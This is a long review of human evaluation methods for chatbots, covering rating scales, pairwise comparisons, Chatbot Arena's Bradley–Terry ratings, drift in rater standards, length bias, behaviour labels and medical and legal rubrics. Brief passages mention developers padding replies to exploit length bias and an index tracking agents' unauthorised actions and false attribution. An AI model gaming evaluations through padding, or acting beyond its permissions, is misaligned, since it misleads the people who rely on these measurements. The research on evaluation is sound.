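Researchers often recruit whichever evaluators are available, so it matters whether different groups would reach the same conclusions. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) tested this with four chatbots and four groups: 46 students who chatted with the systems themselves, 8 students who only read conversations, 32 crowdworkers and 3 chatbot developers. Each group scored conversations from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and made pairwise comparisons.

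The groups rarely agreed closely about individual conversations, whichever method they used. For overall quality, alpha between the students who chatted and the crowdworkers was 0.23 for scores and 0.16 for comparisons. But researchers usually want to know how far apart chatbots are, so Finch and colleagues also compared the sizes of the gaps each group found between the chatbots. They measured gaps in scores in standard deviations and used a similar measure for comparisons, based on how often each chatbot won.

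Scores gave steadier results than comparisons. When groups other than the developers used scores, two groups' estimates of the same gap rarely differed by more than 0.2 on average. With about 100 conversations per chatbot, chance alone would produce differences of roughly 0.15, so there is little sign that these groups saw the chatbots differently.

The developers saw larger gaps between the chatbots than other groups did, so their estimates for many qualities differed from those groups' by more than 0.4, especially in pairwise comparisons. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to predict how ordinary people would judge a chatbot. The study had only three developers, who compared 72 pairs of conversations, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from expertise and how much from those individuals or chance. It also doesn't test whether ratings stay stable over time.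 As chatbots improve, raters may shift their standards and score an unchanged model differently.

Another repair is to give expert raters detailed criteria and train them to apply these consistently. Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeEscalWild* for chatbots that help train police officers by playing civilians in tense encounters. A police de-escalation instructor and a crisis intervention specialist first resolved their scoring differences on four practice scenarios. They scored five models in 12 scenarios, 60 conversations in all, using 15 criteria, each with a guiding question and a scale from 1 to 5.

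The two experts' average weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.73. Agreement was highest, at 0.84, on whether the chatbot stayed in its role and lowest, at 0.58, on whether the civilian's emotions developed realistically over the whole conversation. Even the lowest figure exceeds most of those Finch and colleagues report for conversation scores. But two experts and 12 scenarios are a small basis for a general claim about training.

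The models' scores also differed widely. Three averaged between 3.66 and 4.28 out of 5, while the other two averaged 2.11 and 2.29. Two raters can get a high kappa by agreeing that the two low-scoring models are bad, even if they disagree on the order of the best three. Hasan and colleagues don't report kappa for the best three alone. The experts also saw all five models' conversations side by side, so some of the agreement may come from comparing them and not from the scale or the training.

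### Asking about systems instead of responses

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that even a well-designed rating scale is unsuitable for open-ended tasks, and they propose system-level probabilistic assessment instead. Each rater reads several outputs from two systems, preferably for the same prompts, and estimates the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the first system is better. An answer of 50% means the rater has no idea which is better. Researchers then average the answers and test whether the average differs from 50%.

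Asking raters for probabilities lets them decide how much a system's occasional bad outputs should count, whereas averaging scores fixes that weight in advance. Probabilities are also easier to combine across raters, because 0, 50 and 100% have fixed meanings. To screen out people who misunderstand probability, researchers can ask the question in both directions and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%.

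In the GPT-3 story experiment, raters on average gave each model a better-than-even chance of beating the next smaller one. The chances were 69%, 63% and 57.5% in order of increasing model size, so raters' confidence fell as the models improved. They gave the smallest model a 42% chance of beating the human writer, and the human writer a 54% chance of beating the largest model, though the 54% was not significantly different from 50%. The method recovered all five expected preferences, while scores from 1 to 5 recovered only two. However, the result for the smallest model against the human writer was significant only at the 10% level.

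Raters read five stories by each writer before estimating the probabilities, but they scored only the first. They therefore had more evidence for the estimates than for the scores, which could explain part of the estimates' advantage. A fairer test would have raters score all five stories.

The expected preferences are also assumptions. Larger models probably did write better overall, but nobody established this independently for these stories. If two neighbouring models were equally good, a method that found no difference between them would have been right.

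Probabilities also lack a main advantage of scores, which is showing how much better one system is than another. A rater can be 95% sure of a tiny improvement. In a second experiment, with image generators, raters became more certain as they saw more examples, so a 70% from one study isn't comparable with a 70% from another that showed twice as many. For chatbots, reading several long conversations per system would also take far more time than reading several short stories.

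### No shared best and worst response

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think that averaging scores across people requires a best and a worst response that all raters recognise and score alike. None of these repairs provides that. Standardising instead assumes that raters' scores are comparable once rescaled. In the earlier example, one rater gives X a 5 and Y a 2, while two others each give X a 4 and Y a 5, so X has the higher average. If these are the raters' only scores, standardising turns each rater's preferred response into +1 and the other into −1, and Y wins by two raters to one. This is the right correction if the first rater simply uses more of the scale, but it discards information if that rater feels more strongly.

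Defenders of rating scales can argue that researchers don't need perfect anchors if repeated experiments rank the systems the same way. A correlation of 0.969 between two runs makes it unlikely that the rankings are mostly noise. But a bias that affects both runs in the same way wouldn't lower the correlation, so the correlation can't show that the scores reflect what raters prefer.

Researchers can anchor the bottom of the scale with random replies, which almost everyone will recognise as terrible. The top is harder to anchor, but they could set a human reply at 100 and let better replies score higher, which would also avoid the ceiling effect. However, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a single reference isn't enough to make different raters' numbers comparable. Two raters can agree that the human reply scores 100 and still disagree about how much better a 150 is. Most replies from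 good chatbots are likely to fall in this unanchored upper part of the scale.

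## The case for comparing responses instead of scoring them

A rater who only has to pick the better of two replies doesn't need to decide what a 5 means. A harsh rater might give the two replies to "Didn't get the job" a 2 and a 3, and a lenient one a 4 and a 5, but both would pick the second reply. Pairwise comparison therefore avoids uneven steps between scores, rounding, and disagreement about the ends of the scale. It also has no top score where good replies can cluster.

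### Why comparing may be easier than scoring

Most people can hear which of two musical notes is higher, but few can name a note they hear on its own. Smith and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots, citing a 2005 paper by the psychologists Stewart, Brown and Chater for the claim that people are worse at placing one item on a scale than at telling two items apart. On this account, people have no fixed internal standard and judge each item against others they have encountered recently, so a rater whose first chatbot is terrible may rate the next one generously.

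Scores can also shift with the group of raters. Smith and colleagues found that their 1-to-5 scores depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different crowdworkers were online. They had to collect the scores for all four chatbots at the same time to make them comparable.

However, a comparison gives less information than a good score would, because it shows which response is better but not by how much. The table below uses the hypothetical systems from the earlier ceiling-effect example, whose average utilities differ by 0.4. It shows roughly how many responses raters must read to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The better system wins about 61% of comparisons in every row, so 156 comparisons, or 312 responses, are always enough.

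| True averages | Share of 5s | Responses read, scoring | Responses read, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.9 | 7% and 14% | about 214 | about 312 |
| 4.1 and 4.5 | 54% and 69% | about 284 | about 312 |
| 5.1 and 5.5 | 86% and 93% | about 598 | about 312 |

Scoring takes less reading than comparing until the ceiling effect is severe, and then comparing takes about half as much. The calculation assumes that raters make no mistakes with either method. If the psychologists are right that people make more mistakes when scoring, comparing should do better than it does in the table.

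### ACUTE-Eval

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) describes a method for comparing whole conversations. Researchers collect conversations between people and each of two chatbots, or reuse them from earlier studies, and show a crowdworker one from each chatbot, side by side. The chatbots' messages are in colour and the human partners' are in grey, because the worker should judge only the chatbots. The worker must choose one chatbot in answer to a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" After many such choices, a binomial test shows whether workers chose one chatbot significantly more than half the time.

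Each worker's first comparison is a hidden check in which one speaker is a person and the other is a weak chatbot. The researchers discard the answers of anyone who prefers the chatbot or never gives a reason for their choices. They also limit each worker to a few comparisons, because in trials the results were harder to repeat when one person had too much influence.

Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings of the question and kept those that produced the most agreement. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of workers gave the most common answer. The share was 86.7% when they asked workers to suppose that one speaker was interesting and one boring, and to say who was more interesting. This is weak evidence that the second wording is better, because only about 20 workers answered each question and chance could easily explain the gap. All the workers on a given task also saw the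 same hand-picked pair of conversations. One speaker in that pair was human and the other was a poor chatbot, so the test doesn't show which wording works best for comparing two good chatbots.

The comparisons were often more sensitive than scores from earlier papers. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, comparisons showed significant differences in engagingness for 8 of 10 pairs, while scores showed them for 6. In casual conversations between people and chatbots, however, comparisons showed significant differences for 3 of 9 pairs, while scores showed them for 5.

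Comparisons showed differences in all nine of those pairs when each chatbot talked to itself instead of a person. This method, called self-chat, doesn't need people to hold the conversations, but its results can be misleading. A chatbot from the company Hugging Face ranked fourth of seven for engagingness when it talked to people and last when it talked to itself, because its conversations with itself quickly broke down. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, a 2020 paper on the BlenderBot chatbots, sensibly used self-chat for some design choices and conversations with people for the final evaluation.

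### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, collects comparisons from its visitors. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site uses comparisons because it could not get so many different users to apply one scoring standard. A visitor types any message and gets replies from two anonymous models. The visitor can then keep chatting or vote that one model is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the vote.

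By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of over 3 million. But the conversations in the 2024 data averaged only 1.3 turns, so most votes were about a single reply, whereas ACUTE-Eval compares whole conversations.

Arena has since added votes from longer conversations. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models in March 2026, and began counting those votes in May. Models had an advantage if they appeared on the left or came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena estimates both biases and removes them when it calculates ratings.

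To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. The students spent three to five minutes on each, checking facts with a search engine. Users agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, which Chiang and colleagues consider high. However, users and students both picked GPT-4 Turbo in at least three-quarters of the comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two judges who picked it that often, but chose at random which comparisons it won, would agree 67% to 75% of the time. The agreement is therefore mainly evidence that users and students could both identify the stronger model, and little evidence of how well users judge individual replies.

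### How votes become ratings

Arena can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because a model that meets weaker opponents will win more. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. This gives each chatbot a single rating, R. On the Elo scale, which is familiar from chess, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. A's expected win rate is therefore 1/1.56, or about 64%. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. The expected win rate depends only on the gap between the two ratings, so adding 50 points to every chatbot's rating doesn't change it.

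A program finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. It can also use indirect evidence. If A is rated 100 points above B and B is rated 100 points above C, A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly. Researchers therefore don't need to compare all 45 pairs to rank ten chatbots, which weakens one of the practical arguments for scores.

The model represents each chatbot's strength with one number, so it could not reproduce voters' preferences if they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Li and colleagues found no such cycles for engagingness among their seven chatbots and human speakers. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Arena reweights votes to correct for how often it samples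 each model, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* disputes how trustworthy such rankings are.

Small differences still take many votes to detect. A chatbot with a 10-point lead over its rival should win only 51.4% of their comparisons, and detecting that lead with 80% probability takes about 9,500 comparisons. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before the site lists a model. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known, the margin of error is about 22 points either way.

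### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

Smith and colleagues tested directly whether comparisons detect differences better than scores. They used four related chatbots from the BlenderBot project, which were good in 2021 but are very weak by today's standards. They paired the largest, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with each of the others:

- The length pair used the same model with and without a rule that replies had to be at least 20 tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word.
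- The size pair set the largest model against one with 90 million parameters.
- The fine-tuning pair set it against a model of the same size that had learned from Reddit posts but had no further training on conversations.

The researchers judged each pair in five ways. Two were the single-chatbot methods described earlier, in which a worker marks each reply and then scores the conversation from 1 to 5. In the third, a worker chats and, at every turn, chooses between one reply from each chatbot. The conversation then continues from the chosen reply. The last two used ACUTE-Eval, one on conversations between people and chatbots and the other on self-chats.

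The table shows how often workers said they would prefer the largest chatbot for a long conversation. For the methods that rate one chatbot at a time, Smith and colleagues calculated how often the largest chatbot's ratings would beat the other chatbot's in random draws.

| Method | Length pair | Size pair | Fine-tuning pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reply at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Comparing conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
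| Comparing self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marking each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Scoring the conversation from 1 to 5 | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Comparing whole conversations worked best for two models that differed in response length, scoring conversations worked best for two that differed in size, and choosing a reply at each turn worked best for two that differed in fine-tuning. The amount of paid work each method needed to reach a significant result followed roughly the same pattern. Smith and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall.

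The Reddit-trained chatbot's replies may often have made little sense in context, which is obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation who has a better reply to choose from. People reading finished conversations noticed less. Asked which speaker sounded more human, workers picked the fine-tuned chatbot 93% of the time when choosing between replies at each turn, but only 54% of the time when comparing whole conversations between a chatbot and a person.

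The 93% figures are slightly inflated because they exclude the first turn and count each conversation as a win for whichever chatbot won more turns. Counting the remaining turns separately gives 82% for preference, still the highest figure for that pair. The result for the size pair is less certain because scores beat comparisons of conversations with people by only four or five points on each question, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 68 scored conversations per chatbot. However, *Don't Forget Your ABC's* also found comparisons less sensitive than 1-to-5 scores.

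The experiment also treats a higher win rate for the largest chatbot as a sign of a better method, which is reasonable only if that chatbot is better. In the length pair, the two chatbots differed only in how much they wrote, and workers who chose the longer replies often gave reasons such as "detailed" or "information". Seeing the replies side by side may have helped them notice useful content, or may only have made the extra length more obvious.

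### Rising standards and steady preferences

Scores and comparisons may also hold up differently over time. A chatbot that impressed people in 2023 may disappoint them a year later, even if it hasn't changed, because they have since used better ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1,260,967 blind Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only models whose versions were fixed, either by a dated release from the developer or by publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

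Arena's four buttons record two kinds of judgement. A vote for one reply is a comparison, while a vote that both are bad is an absolute judgement. Chen and colleagues could therefore see whether each kind changed over time.

They compared each pair of models only with itself at other times. In simplified form, their main calculation is

chance of a "both are bad" vote = the pair's own baseline + monthly change × months elapsed

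Users reject both replies more often when both models are weak, and the baseline adjusts for this. Without it, the overall share of rejections could change only because Arena had added better models or removed bad ones.

The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Meanwhile, the models on the site improved so much that an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across all models, users rejected both replies about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

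Preferences between the models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes (votes for one of the two replies) changed by 0.00 points a month. Given the uncertainty, it could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points over the seven and a half months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models. Since 92% of the votes date from 2024, the evidence for stability is good for that year but weak before it.

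Harder prompts could also have caused the rise in rejections. Chen and colleagues did not have the text of the prompts, but the data included labels for each prompt's language, subject and seven kinds of difficulty. Adjusting for these reduced the monthly rise only slightly, to 1.63 points. Among easy English prompts with a single reply, the rise was 1.30 points a month. Prompts could still have become harder in ways the labels missed, but to explain the rise, those changes would need to have a much larger effect than the ones the labels captured.

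The researchers also checked whether changes to the website explained the rise in rejections. They found 56 changes to the voting page in the public code. Between one change and the next, rejections still rose by 1.03 points a month. Jumps at the eleven biggest changes were no larger on average than jumps at comparison dates without a major change.

Among voters who returned over at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month for the same voter, so the rise doesn't come only from harsher people joining the site. Newcomers who arrived later were also more likely to reject both replies in their first recorded vote. Together with the other checks, this makes rising standards the most likely explanation. It doesn't show whether people started to demand more or to notice more faults, because either would produce the same votes.

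Researchers can also use unchanged models to correct for the drift. Suppose rejections in comparisons involving one model rise from 17% to 23% over three months, while rejections for unchanged pairs that don't include it rise by 5 points. The general change in standards then accounts for five of the six points, leaving one to explain. Chen and colleagues call this re-anchoring. They tested it on 18 frequently judged models, estimating each month's shift only from pairs that excluded the model being tested. Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, and only three models still had a significant rise.

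The study identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in the same household or office. Its data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or slower since. Its absolute judgement is a button that rejects two replies at once, not a score from 1 to 5 for one reply. Such scores may well drift for the same reason, but not always downwards. Chen and colleagues cite a study of an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

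Stable preferences aren't necessarily accurate either. If voters always favoured longer replies, their choices could stay the same for years and still be a poor guide to quality. And a company that wants to know whether its users are satisfied today should use their current standard, not correct for how it has risen.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison doesn't show whether either response is good enough, as defenders of rating scales point out. Bradley–Terry ratings have the same limitation because they show only how chatbots compare with one another.

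Arena's "both are bad" button records some of this missing information, but it may have little effect on the ratings. When Chen and colleagues calculated their own ratings, they counted such a vote as half a win for each model, the same as a tie between two excellent replies. In the converted chats that Arena began counting in 2026, users can skip the vote, and Arena uses only votes for one model or the other. Chen and colleagues suggest always asking both which response is better and whether each is acceptable. This seems the best answer to the objection, although it again requires absolute judgements, which need to be corrected for drift.

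Showing responses side by side also makes their length more noticeable. When Smith and colleagues tested two chatbots that differed in reply length, the one with longer replies won 77% of side-by-side comparisons of conversations with people, but only 58% when workers scored the conversations separately. Chatbot developers could exploit this by making replies longer without making them better.

Arena's researchers tried to remove the effect statistically. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research organisation that then ran the site, added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. With length alone, the calculation becomes

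log-odds that A wins = A's strength − B's strength + c × relative difference in length

The relative difference is (A's length − B's length) ÷ (their combined length), which LMSYS then rescales. Twenty extra tokens count for little if the replies have 500 and 520 tokens, but for much more if they have 20 and 40. The program estimates c and the models' strengths together from the votes. If longer replies tend to win regardless of which model writes them, c is positive and verbose models get less credit for their wins.

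Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. At least some rankings depended heavily on style. After LMSYS corrected for length and all three kinds of formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The correction can also remove credit that a longer reply earned with a useful explanation, because the calculation can't separate useful detail from padding. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised experiments. For example, raters could compare two versions of the same answer that differ only in padding. The corrected and uncorrected rankings are most useful together, since a model whose position changes after the correction may be winning on style, useful detail or both.

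A chatbot that occasionally fails badly can also win most of its comparisons, because losing with an abusive reply counts no more than losing with a slightly dull one. Suppose a chatbot wins 64% of its comparisons with a rival, a lead of 100 rating points. If 1% of its replies then become so harmful that they always lose, its win rate falls to 63.4% and its lead to about 95 points. That small drop greatly understates how much the change should matter to users.

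Average scores have the same weakness, and a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations would rarely appear in the few that raters read for Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's system-level assessment. Arena now tracks some failures separately with its Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, which measures problems such as unauthorised actions and false attribution. The index uses sessions in which models carry out tasks as agents, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary conversation.

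## The case for counting specific behaviours and checking written criteria

A comparison shows which reply a rater prefers but not why. One rater might choose the second reply to "Didn't get the job" for its advice, and another for its length. Questions such as "How good is this?" and "Which is better?" leave each rater to decide what matters. "Does this reply contradict something the chatbot said earlier?" is much narrower, and most careful readers should be able to answer it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of written criteria, argues that a single overall score doesn't show the reasons behind it and is easily swayed by superficial features, whereas raters can check criteria one at a time.

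### ABC-Eval

ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation) tests this idea in ordinary conversation. Finch and colleagues introduced it in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, using four chatbots that are now long outdated. Their failure rates don't apply to current ones, but the comparison of rating methods is still useful.

Forty-six undergraduates held the study's 400 conversations, each with at least 30 messages, about half of them from the chatbot. Raters then marked every chatbot message yes or no for 16 behaviours. Ten are faults, such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user, getting a fact wrong or insulting someone. The other six are good or neutral, such as asking a follow-up question or using a fact correctly. A chatbot's score for each behaviour is the share of its messages that show it.

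It took work to make even these narrow questions clear. In a first trial, raters tracked four to nine labels at once, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18. The researchers then split the labels into eight tasks with one to four labels each. Among raters with a graduate-level education, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50, though the two trials used different conversations. In the main study, raters practised each task on three specially written conversations, saw an explanation of every mistake, and had to make no more than one or two mistakes on the third to pass. They came from a professional annotation company because too few Amazon Mechanical Turk workers passed the training.

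Finch and colleagues compared the labels with three other methods, each covering eight qualities: scoring every message from 1 to 5, scoring the whole conversation from 1 to 5, and choosing between two conversations. A second rater repeated the work on 100 conversations. The raters agreed more on most labels than on most scores and comparisons.

The students who had held the conversations judged their overall quality. Labels for emotional understanding, relevance and consistency also generally predicted those judgements better than scores for the same qualities did, and comparisons predicted them worst. Together, the labels explained more of the differences in those judgements than any other method did.

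The results for sensitivity were less clear. The four chatbots form six pairs, and the researchers counted how many pairs differed significantly on each measure at the 5% level, using 32 conversations per chatbot. The table shows the averages of those counts.

| Method | Average number of pairs separated (out of 6) | Median rating time |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour labels | 3.31 | 15.2 minutes per conversation for the final set, 25.6 for all 16 |
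| Scores for each message | 3.25 | 19.9 minutes per conversation |
| Scores for the whole conversation | 2.25 | 2.8 minutes per conversation |
| Comparisons | 0.75 | 4.4 minutes per pair of conversations |

On average, the labels were no more sensitive than message scores. Both methods produce about 15 verdicts per conversation, but these aren't independent, so the counts probably overstate the advantage over methods that judge each conversation once.

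The most sensitive labels were not the best predictors of overall quality. Correct use of facts separated five of the six pairs and factual errors separated all six, but the knowledge labels predicted quality poorly. Common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors, yet they separated only two pairs.

Labelling a conversation took more than five times as long as scoring it. Holding the conversation took about another eight minutes, bringing the total to about 23 minutes with labels and 11 with a score. Researchers could therefore score about twice as many conversations as they could label in the same time. Finch and colleagues accept that conversation scores may be the most efficient way to measure overall quality, but they recommend adding labels to find a chatbot's particular strengths and weaknesses.

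The weak result for comparisons seems to conflict with psychologists' claim that people are better at telling two items apart than at placing one on a scale. Conversation scores separated more pairs of chatbots than comparisons did on seven of the eight qualities, and the two methods tied on overall quality. One reason is that a chatbot has to win at least 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, for the result to be significant when there are no ties. The ceiling effect was also probably too mild to favour comparisons, since these chatbots averaged between 3.3 and 4.1 out of 5 for quality in a pilot study. The psychologists may still be right about human judgement, because a method that suits people's abilities can need more data than other methods.

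### A rubric for one conversation

ABC-Eval asks the same questions about every message. That works for self-contradiction, which is nearly always a fault, but not for requirements that apply only once, such as telling a particular patient to stop taking a particular drug. Researchers have therefore turned to rubrics written for individual conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are positive for something a reply should do and negative for something it shouldn't. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the usual formula:

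score = points for all criteria that apply ÷ total positive points available

Suppose someone writes this rubric for the user who didn't get the job. The first reply only sympathises, while the second also gives advice but assumes an interview the user never mentioned.

| Criterion | Points | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the disappointment | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Recognises that this is one of several rejections | +3 | +3 | +3 |
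| Suggests a practical next step | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Assumes something the user didn't say | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | 12 available | 8 (67%) | 6 (50%) |

The rubric shows that the result occurs because the second reply loses more points for its assumption than it gains for its advice. Raters also know from the rubric to look for assumptions, but a rater who misses this one will give the second reply 12 out of 12.

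### HealthBench

OpenAI applied this method in HealthBench, a test of medical conversation released in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation. The physicians wrote rubrics covering matters such as accuracy and safety. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists the parts of each rubric item as a criterion, a number of points, and a mark for whether the response met it. The points run from −10 to +10, and a model judge usually applies the criteria.

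Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases, physicians who judged the same response on the same criterion disagreed. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two marks drawn at random would differ about 35% of the time. Pairs of physicians differed about 22% of the time, which gives an alpha of roughly 0.38. This agreement is clearly better than chance, but low for yes-or-no questions answered by experts.

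Correcting for harsh physicians would do little to reduce disagreement, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. The particular combination of conversation, response and criterion accounted for far more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although clarity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

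Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians agreed about clearly good and bad responses but disagreed about borderline ones. Some of this pattern is automatic, because the researchers used the same marks to measure both quality and disagreement. A weaker pattern remained when they left out the mark they were trying to predict.

Other studies support written criteria more strongly. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of health assistants, automated ratings based on yes-or-no criteria agreed with six experts at a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for ratings based on general principles. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) had two patient actors complete the same ten scenarios with physicians and two AI systems. Total rubric scores ranked the three similarly for both actors, with a rank correlation of 0.915, while rankings from general 1-to-5 scales varied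 more. However, the second study used only ten scenarios, and medicine has more settled answers than consolation does.

A yes-or-no format doesn't by itself make a question clear. In *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), three people judged each of 803 examples from car assistants. Their agreement was moderate or better on most criteria, but lower on whether the assistant had asked for clarification when it needed to and whether it had responded well when the user questioned its answer. Raters may agree that an assistant asked a question but disagree about whether the driver's request was unclear enough to need one.

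Raters may agree more easily on faults than on merits. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test of Chinese medical consultations, agreement between physicians and GPT-5 was 0.920 on negative criteria and 0.768 on positive ones. But the agreement coefficient tends to be high when nearly all verdicts are the same, which is likely if serious faults are rare.

### When faults become rare

Researchers chose the ABC-Eval labels partly from lists of faults that earlier chatbots often showed. But insults were so rare among the four chatbots tested that the label for them did not distinguish the chatbots in any of the six pairs. That may have been the right result, since all four were polite. Chatbots can still differ in how often they show rare faults, but detecting the difference takes far more work.

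The next table covers the case where one chatbot shows a fault twice as often as another. Its figures come from the earlier formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, assuming ABC-Eval's rating time and 15 chatbot replies per conversation.

| How often each chatbot shows the fault | Replies needed per chatbot | Rating time per chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | about 430 | about 7 hours |
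| 0.5% and 1% | about 4,670 | about 79 hours |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | about 47,100 | about 795 hours |

Each tenfold fall in the rate of a fault makes the work about ten times greater.

HealthBench has a similar problem with merits that most models now have. Besides the criteria for individual conversations, it has 34 "consensus" criteria that are reused across many conversations. OpenAI reports that seven of its models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 32.0% and 59.8% on the full benchmark, but between 82.6% and 92.8% on the consensus criteria. Some large differences even reversed. On the full benchmark, gpt-oss-120b led the small model o3-mini by 57.6% to 37.8%, but on the consensus criteria o3-mini scored 91.1% and gpt-oss-120b scored 90.0%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the consensus criteria probably separate current ones even less.

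Supporters of rubrics can reply that the full benchmark still separated the models because physicians had written demanding criteria for particular conversations. On OpenAI's subset of 1,000 harder conversations, the same models scored between 0% and 31.6%. By April 2026, OpenAI was also reporting results on a newer test, HealthBench Professional, which deducts points from replies longer than 2,000 characters because a longer reply has more chances to meet criteria.

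Physicians may also agree less on harder criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed judgements on only the 34 consensus criteria, so their analysis doesn't show how well physicians agree on the thousands of criteria that best separate models. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two groups of physicians apply about 30 criteria to each response in another medical test, and it describes their agreement as substantial but uneven.

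Someone also has to keep writing new criteria as chatbots improve. Lin and colleagues have language models revise rubrics, starting from a few human examples. But models that write criteria without human guidance often miss what matters. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what savings of 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but doesn't mention an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards a reply that asks for the rate, while the model-written one rewards a reply that assumes 3% and calculates the total correctly.

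A count of zero is still useful. If a rater finds no insults in 1,500 replies, the true rate is probably below 0.2%. Neither an average score nor a win rate gives a company that assurance about a particular fault.

### What a list can miss

A reply can meet every criterion and still be dull, tactless or wrong in a way nobody foresaw. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions of each piece of work, under instructions designed to produce three levels of quality. Lawyers from the same group gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise comparisons.

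The order produced by the comparisons closely matched the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. Comparing also took less than half as long. The gap was smaller for individual judgements. Comparisons favoured the intended version 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, where guessing would give 50%. With about 50 comparisons per task, even this modest accuracy was enough to put three versions in the right order.

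The intended order is an assumption, although a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged that the instructions produced realistic differences in quality. If two versions were equally good, similar rubric scores would be correct. The rubrics also date from 2024, and a model from 2026 may have met many of their criteria at all three levels. In that case, the result partly reflects outdated criteria rather than a weakness of lists in general. Even so, the result is strong evidence that rubrics written by experts can miss differences that other experts recognise when they see two pieces of work side by side.

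*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, argues that a bare preference gives no reasons, no feedback, and no grade that still holds when the set of answers changes. It also cites a study of US exams in which a judge that compared answers using a rubric did only as well as one that applied the rubric to each answer separately. Comparing answers may therefore lose its advantage when the judge has to follow a rubric.

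In other cases, a list of criteria brings judges much closer to people's overall preferences. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of responses, often choosing pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. Given these criteria, seven language models agreed with the human preference 73% to 85% of the time, up from 39% to 57% without them. One model's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight.

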